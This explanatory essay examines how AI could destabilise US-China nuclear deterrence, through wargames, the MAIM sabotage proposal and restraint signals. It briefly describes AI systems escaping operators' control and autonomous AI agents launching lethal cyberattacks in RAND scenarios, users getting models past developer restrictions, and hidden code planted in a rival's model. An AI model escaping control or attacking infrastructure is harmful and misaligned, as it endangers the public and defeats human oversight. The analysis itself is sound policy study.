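The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed and more in storage. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine.

Most of this build-up has older causes than AI. Xi Jinping began it about ten years ago so that enough weapons would survive a first attack, according to the Bulgarian news report *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*. The choice of silos also suggests that AI was not the main concern, because an attacker can find them without new software. Silos make more sense as a way to use up an attacker's warheads. The United States would need 640 warheads to target each silo with two,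 more than a third of those it has deployed.

AI is more likely to affect when China's nuclear build-up stops. Suppose China has 620 warheads and expects one in ten to survive an attack, leaving it with 62. If American software halves the survival rate, China needs 1,240 warheads to keep 62. A government can't easily decide how many warheads are enough if it can't tell how good its rival's software will become. Xi has not accepted President Trump's calls for China to join arms control commitments, and Buckley suggests, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, that fear of AI could make China less willing to accept limits.

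American officials also fear this build-up. Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China was on pace to deploy as many strategic nuclear weapons as the United States by 2035 or sooner. To grow from 620 warheads to 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, and at that rate it would have roughly 1,475 in 2035. Billingslea's forecast would therefore come true only if China sped up or the United States cut its own force.

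### How the build-up could lead to war by accident

Billingslea also told the senators that China was moving to launch on warning, which he said created "sort of a hair trigger kind of environment", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). The new silos, which China can't hide, make this policy more attractive. But a country that launches on warning has to recognize every false alarm. If it has 20 serious ones and its officers have a 99 percent chance of dismissing each correctly, there is an 18 percent chance that they get at least one wrong. If their chance of dismissing each correctly is 95 percent, that risk rises to 64 percent.

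AI could reduce false alarms by comparing data from many sensors, but it could also produce convincing mistakes. Some researchers in Buckley's review worry that commanders will trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. Software that searches for signs of an American attack could repeat the failure of the KGB's Operation RYAN, which treated a blood donor campaign as a warning of attack.

If Chinese commanders believe that the United States can hit any mobile missile launcher soon after it moves, they may want to scatter the launchers before a crisis gets serious. American analysts would see nuclear missiles leaving their garrisons and might conclude that China was preparing to attack.

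China's submarines reduce the danger as long as China believes they are well hidden. If it begins to doubt that, an American submarine following a Chinese one could look like the start of a first strike, even if such tracking is routine in peacetime.

The risk may be greatest with missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. According to Billingslea, China has built thousands of intermediate-range ballistic and cruise missiles, and virtually all of them can carry either type. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might bomb these missiles to protect its ships and bases. If it destroyed some nuclear-armed ones by mistake, Chinese leaders could think it was trying to disarm China.

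### What Americans recommended in RAND's exercises

RAND has been running exercises about sudden crises involving *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is, by one common definition, AI that can do every intellectual task a person can. It publishes the results under the shared title *Infinite Potential*. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They hear a briefing, discuss what to do and then hear a second briefing, in which the situation has usually worsened.

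One scenario, Cyber Surprise, begins with the discovery that China has a system called LING MAO that automatically finds and repairs software flaws. American spies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the attacker could also be someone else, or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

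RAND ran six sessions of the wargame Cyber Surprise in 2025, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI system, LING MAO, or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in power, and some thought this justified risking retaliation. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

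LING MAO began by repairing flaws in Chinese software. This was about as defensive as a cyber operation can be, but it hurt the United States, whose agencies had been relying on those flaws. It is an unusually clear example of Jervis's security dilemma. The participants had better reasons for alarm once the cyberattacks began, though they still did not know who was responsible.

In another scenario, Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support. In the six runs that *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes, participants often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

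They disagreed about how far to go against China, largely because they disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. In a third scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there was a similar split over who was to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this scenario.

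| Scenario | What participants believed | What they tended to recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots | Whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting advantage | A more aggressive response, bypassing normal government procedures |
| Two Moonshots | Falling behind China is worse than the danger from AI itself | Slowing China down or speeding up American AI |
| Two Moonshots | The danger from AI itself is worse | Giving up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China |
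| Robot Insurgency | China carried out the cyberattack | Treating it as an act of war and acting first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Robot Insurgency | An AI system acting on its own carried it out | Working quickly with China to secure networks |

In Robot Insurgency, the second briefing reveals that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible for the attacks. By then, a government that had blamed China would have been preparing to fight the country whose help it most needed. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made participants favor more aggressive action.

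### How much the exercises can show

Many of the participants were not officials. Smith and colleagues counted 50 people across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, of whom 17 were current or former members of the government and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Cyber Surprise also mixed analysts and outside experts with some former senior officials.

The format probably made bold action look less dangerous than it would be. The designers wrote both briefings in advance, and nobody played the Chinese government, so a participant who recommended sabotage did not have to face China's response. The designers also prepared the options that participants discussed. RAND did not assign beliefs at random. Some people may have believed in a first-mover advantage because they already favored a tough policy toward China, in which case changing their minds about AI might not change their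 advice.

A writer for War on the Rocks argues that a wargame played only a few times is useful largely for showing how and why players reach their decisions. On that basis, the "use-it-or-lose-it" reasoning in Cyber Surprise is more informative than the number of players who wanted sabotage. It shows that people with some knowledge of national security can arrive at the argument for preventive attack within two hours, while knowing very little about the rival's system. It doesn't show how often a real president would accept that argument, which Truman and Eisenhower rejected when their own officials made it.

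RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study more directly when a competitor in AI might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect that choice (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

In an exercise on 21 July 2026, the research center CSIS had members of two House committees defend the United States against cyberattacks planned by an AI agent playing China. According to a press release from EIN Presswire, the scenario began with Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in 2027, followed by attacks on American ports, railways and airports. Michael McCaul, the Republican congressman who led the participating members, said that China was "no longer months behind us in AI development" and called for a decisive American lead. Published estimates at the time still put the best openly available Chinese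 models three to seven months behind. McCaul may have had better information from classified briefings, but beliefs about the gap can shape policy even if they are wrong.

In August 2026, CNAS (2026) urged the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got it first. CNAS also recommended diplomatic channels with China about AI. The preparations could undermine this diplomacy, since Chinese officials who learn of them will have less reason to trust the talks.

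### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, told the Senate in December 2025 that this was an important step but diplomats still had to work out exactly what it meant. According to Buckley, the two governments have held no official talks on the subject since.

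On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. 聯合新聞網 reported that they did not discuss the use of AI in nuclear weapons. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Clubic. Both accounts could be true if Trump and Xi discussed AI separately. Bessent's wording covers more than nuclear weapons, but does not specify what counts as a major decision or how involved people must be.

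Neither agreement addresses the Chinese researchers' greatest fear. A president who approved a strike after 90 seconds, using a target list drawn up by software, would still have made the decision personally. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told Buckley that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

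A promise about that information would be harder to negotiate. To reassure China that its missiles are safe, the United States would have to reveal what its software can and can't find, which would help China hide them. China has little reason to accept such a promise without proof, but it would not want to help the United States test its software on real Chinese launchers.

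## Proposals to stop a rival's AI lead by sabotage, or to make attack unnecessary

The United States and China have no agreement that would reassure either one about a lead in AI. In the best-known proposal for preventing such a lead, each state threatens to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects. Many analysts think this would make war more likely and have looked for ways to make such attacks futile or unnecessary.

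### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The sabotage proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their warning that a state with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Rivals would also be in danger if that state lost control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expected great powers to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded. They called the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

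The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Hackers secretly spoil its training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.
3. If that fails, the state openly launches cyberattacks.
4. As a last resort, it bombs data centers or the power stations that supply them.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds other possibilities, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data center's cables, assassinating researchers, or setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country.

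The threats are supposed to be stable because a government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing for dominance, so both sides would slow down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also thought MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that states would probably make such threats anyway and that stabilizing measures could make them safer.

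MAIM is therefore both a forecast and a recommendation, and the forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad. Delaney puts rough odds on the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps hold |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
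| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same numbers give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage succeeds but the United States refuses to back down. This second outcome would not necessarily mean war, since the United States might move its AI projects somewhere safer. But for every three cases in which MAIM works, there would be two in which China carries out the sabotage and the dispute continues.

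### Whether the rival would notice in time

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because China's spies are capable and American companies are not secure enough to keep them out. But many influential people in China doubt that the current type of AI model can produce superintelligence, so they could follow the research accurately and still fail to see what it would lead to.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could examine the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead. American analysts misjudged the missile gap even though missiles are large and satellites can photograph them.

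Sabotage also requires weak security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Even if that level of security exists, it may not last, because AI is getting better at finding and repairing flaws in software. If hacking and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

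### How much time sabotage buys

If two countries are improving their AI at the same speed, a six-month stoppage cuts a seven-month lead to one month. If the leader is moving twice as fast, it makes up the lost ground within six months of restarting. To keep such a leader from pulling further ahead, the rival would have to stop the leader's work half the time, or three-quarters of the time if the leader were moving four times as fast. (If the leader is k times as fast, the fraction is 1 − 1/k.) The rival would therefore have to attack successfully again and again, and the leader would repair its defenses after each attack.

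The computers that train the largest models are concentrated in a few places, so they are fairly easy to damage. The United States could spread them over many sites or put them underground. Delaney notes that this would take time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The claim would cost almost nothing to make, and it alone might stop the Pentagon from trusting the model with weapons.

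*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* in the month it appeared. As Mazarr later summarized the argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

### Red lines

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious *red line*, an act that triggers retaliation, because everybody knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* cites this as a basic difference between MAIM and the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that the current proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence.

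A red line could be drawn at the point where AI begins to improve itself, but that happens gradually. Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose sharply in 2026, for example, but no particular day stands out as the time to attack. A country could also expand its data centers a little at a time so that no single step seemed to justify a war.

Delaney's review, which draws on Hendrycks and Khoja's reply among other works, gives two answers to this objection. The first is that vague threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that none ever would. The second is that the attacks would show where the line is. China would probably start with hacking and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before the attacks escalated.

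The second answer works only if the victim knows that it was attacked and by whom. When secret sabotage makes a training run fail, the failure may look like an ordinary bug. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation, but it also means the victim gets no warning to stop. Rendall and colleagues raise a related danger, that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

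### Whether the target would back down

American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about leading in superintelligence. China might also offer to slow its own AI projects in return, which would make a deal easier to accept. But giving in to sabotage could look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences. Data centers also serve the rest of the economy, so an attack on one could seem more hostile than China intended.

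According to Mazarr, each superpower's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack kept the peace in the Cold War. MAIM would reverse this by requiring each state to be constantly ready to attack first, on evidence that might be wrong. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

### What happens if progress is too fast

Suppose a rival notices a dangerous project that still needs 12 months of work at the normal pace. The rival takes four months to check the evidence, decide what to do and prepare an attack. If the project continues at the normal pace, the rival has eight months to spare, and at twice the pace it has two. At four times the pace, the project finishes in three months, before the rival is ready.

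Rehman and colleagues argued that a state could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence before anyone struck. MAIM would therefore work worst against a sudden jump to an overwhelming lead, which is the case it was designed for.

Delaney thinks the jump will probably take months or years, which is slow enough for China to notice. If progress is much slower, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM therefore matters most when progress is slow enough for a rival to notice but fast enough to produce a lead worth attacking.

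Even if progress were twice as fast, which is roughly what METR estimates for Anthropic, the rival in the example would still have two months. It could gain more time by breaking into the leader's networks well in advance, though it might lose that access before it needed it. It could also attack sooner, on weaker evidence. Fast progress may therefore lead to more attacks on harmless projects as well as missed chances to stop dangerous ones.

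### When leaders would be tempted to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used three scenarios to study whether AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability low, and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. MAIM is mostly about the second case.

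The difference may be because a state that already has AGI has better weapons and knows what the technology can do. But Truman's refusal to attack during the American nuclear monopoly shows that a monopoly does not have to lead to war.

Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash consider most important. The last column of this table applies them to the United States and China, using evidence from earlier cases:

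| Variable | What adds to the pressure to attack | The United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected shift in power | It is large, fast and lasting | Experts disagree; the American lead in models is now about seven months |
| How well an attack would work | It would stop the rival for a long time | Data centers are fixed targets, but a rival can copy models and rebuild |
| What an attack would cost | The rival could do little in return | Enormous for a missile strike, much less for sabotage that nobody can trace |
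| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect to fight the rival anyway | Most dangerous in a crisis over Taiwan |

The risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be quick and the first country to build it will stay ahead. They must also believe that force would work and that they could accept the consequences. A leader who expects the first country to stay ahead but has no practical way to stop the rival is more likely to speed up research at home.

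These variables describe beliefs, so a government might attack over a lead that doesn't exist. Import AI therefore concludes that telling officials how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but could also persuade them that an attack is worthwhile.

### Making an attack fail, cost too much or seem unnecessary

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, divides the options for preventing such an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance.

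*Denial* means making an attack likely to fail, for example by hiding data centers, strengthening their defenses or keeping spare capacity in allied countries. The defending state must spend most of the money before any attack, and extra security may slow its own research. Partial protection may achieve little, because the attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Attackers who risk little are also hard to discourage, even if they will probably fail. For example, a hacker with a one-in-50 chance of success will keep trying if failure has no consequences.

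*Punishment* means threatening to retaliate. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably do a lot to deter a large missile attack on data centers, but nobody would expect a nuclear response to a cut cable. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may not deter it, because a state that is behind in AI might accept damage to its own weak program in exchange for crippling a much better one. A threat to retaliate also does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

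*Reassurance* means making it more attractive not to attack. The United States could share some technology with Chinese companies, be more open about its plans, or even leave its own data centers vulnerable. Mueller expects reassurance to be difficult because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He also warns that the approaches can conflict, since a state can't both protect its data centers as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure a rival.

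Some measures have few such drawbacks. Getting better at tracing anonymous attacks threatens nobody, and spare capacity has little offensive use. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The American government may be unable to follow this advice, because AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate when seeking investors.

China may not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. In that case, sabotage would damage the projects China was learning from.

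### Kreps on the dangerous period before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, during a long period in which governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes shortening this period by moving faster, while letting other governments see test results and how much computing power each project uses. Once AGI exists, it might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

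Kreps makes a good case for openness, but the case for speed is weaker. Faster progress would make the sudden shifts in Powell's model more likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that racing already encourages companies to neglect safety. Openness is also hard to sustain when a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. If AI development speeds up in secret, the dangerous period may be shorter but riskier.

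### Mazarr's resilience and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single step giving one country control over the others. Many of the benefits would take years to arrive, because scientists would still have to check discoveries and factories would have to make things. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed disease or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Bombing a rival's data centers would do little about most of these.

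His alternative, *Resilient Equilibrium*, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States gathers better intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse.
- It keeps investing so that it does not fall far behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr acknowledges that the promise would do little by itself. Resilience is the core of the plan because it would reduce the damage whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI system.

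Mazarr's argument depends heavily on the assumption that change will be gradual. Even small steps can add up to a large shift if they come faster than governments can respond. Mazarr accepts that leaders might believe in a sudden lead even if he is right that none is coming, but notes that neither government seems to be acting on that belief so far.

The *Rideout* strategy depends less on how quickly AGI arrives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons quickly. They do not present the strategy as a way to win or slow the AI race.

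Developing counters faster would shorten the time a rival has an advantage, but an army may have to prepare them against weapons nobody has seen. Some of those counters could also look threatening, as China's software for repairing its own flaws did to the American players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Such an advantage may never be possible, but a rival that expects one might still attack to prevent it. Patell and Guest think a state could earn some trust with superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja simply assert that states cannot trust each other with it.

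They identify two main problems. The United States might not keep its promise once it was far stronger, which is the commitment problem in Powell's model. Its intentions may also change. A new president may not feel bound by an old promise, and the same president may want different things once they become possible.

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of *costly signal*:

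| Signal | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | The state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
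| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

The first three examples show how the signals work in general, and armies usually mobilize to show resolve instead of restraint.

A hypothetical example shows why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 60 to an aggressive one, which also gains a chance, worth 50, to conquer its rival later. The peaceful state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to reassure the rival, but the aggressive state would accept it too, so the rival couldn't tell them apart.

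With a deposit, by contrast, a state loses 60 only if it attacks. An aggressive state that values conquest at 50 would therefore lose more than it gained by attacking, while a peaceful state eventually gets its money back. But if AI raises the value of conquest to 500, the same deposit is far too small.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to capture the chips at the same time, but attacking two places at once is harder than attacking one. Patell and Guest admit that this plan is far outside current policy, and an American government worried about sabotage would be reluctant to leave its chips where others could destroy them.

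More conventional measures include giving Congress more control over the first use of force and over secret weapons programs. These would make a promise somewhat harder to break. They could also alarm a rival, which might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

### Why uncertainty can help

The rival does not have to fully believe American promises of restraint. Suppose it will attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the United States will destroy it as an independent power. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the promises have to convince it that the chance of the United States using that advantage to destroy it is no more than 10 percent. But if it sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it were, the promises only have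 to bring the chance of such use down to 40 percent, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

A rival that expects to catch up within two years also needs the promise to hold only for those two years, so Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical than it first appears.

Kreps treats uncertainty as the main danger, but this is compatible with the view that uncertainty can help. It can calm a frightened government by making it less sure of the threat, but it can also make a calm government start to worry about one. For example, public doubts about whether AI can find submarines probably reassure China, while secret American research on the subject probably worries it.

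### Guarantees that remove the option

The strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, would make an attack impossible. A state might build AI that lacks the most dangerous abilities or refuses to help attack another country. It might also build *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

Developers can't yet do this reliably. Users still find ways to make AI models do things their developers tried to prevent. A model that refuses to design a weapon might still help with ordinary research that leads to one, or help build a new model without the restriction. A guarantee that survived every later generation of AI would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in it.

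Engineers might build some of the limits into AI chips. Proposed devices called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would restrict what the chips could do, and other countries could in principle check that the devices were working, but the technology may still take several years to develop. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think limits on AI in general would be nearly impossible to verify without inspections that exposed military and commercial secrets. So they make a more modest proposal, that the leading states and companies agree on separate hardware or other markings for military AI so rivals can at least tell it apart from civilian AI.

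Both ideas cover only the chips a rival knows about. To be fully reassured, the rival would also need evidence that no secret data center existed, which Patell and Guest think might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.
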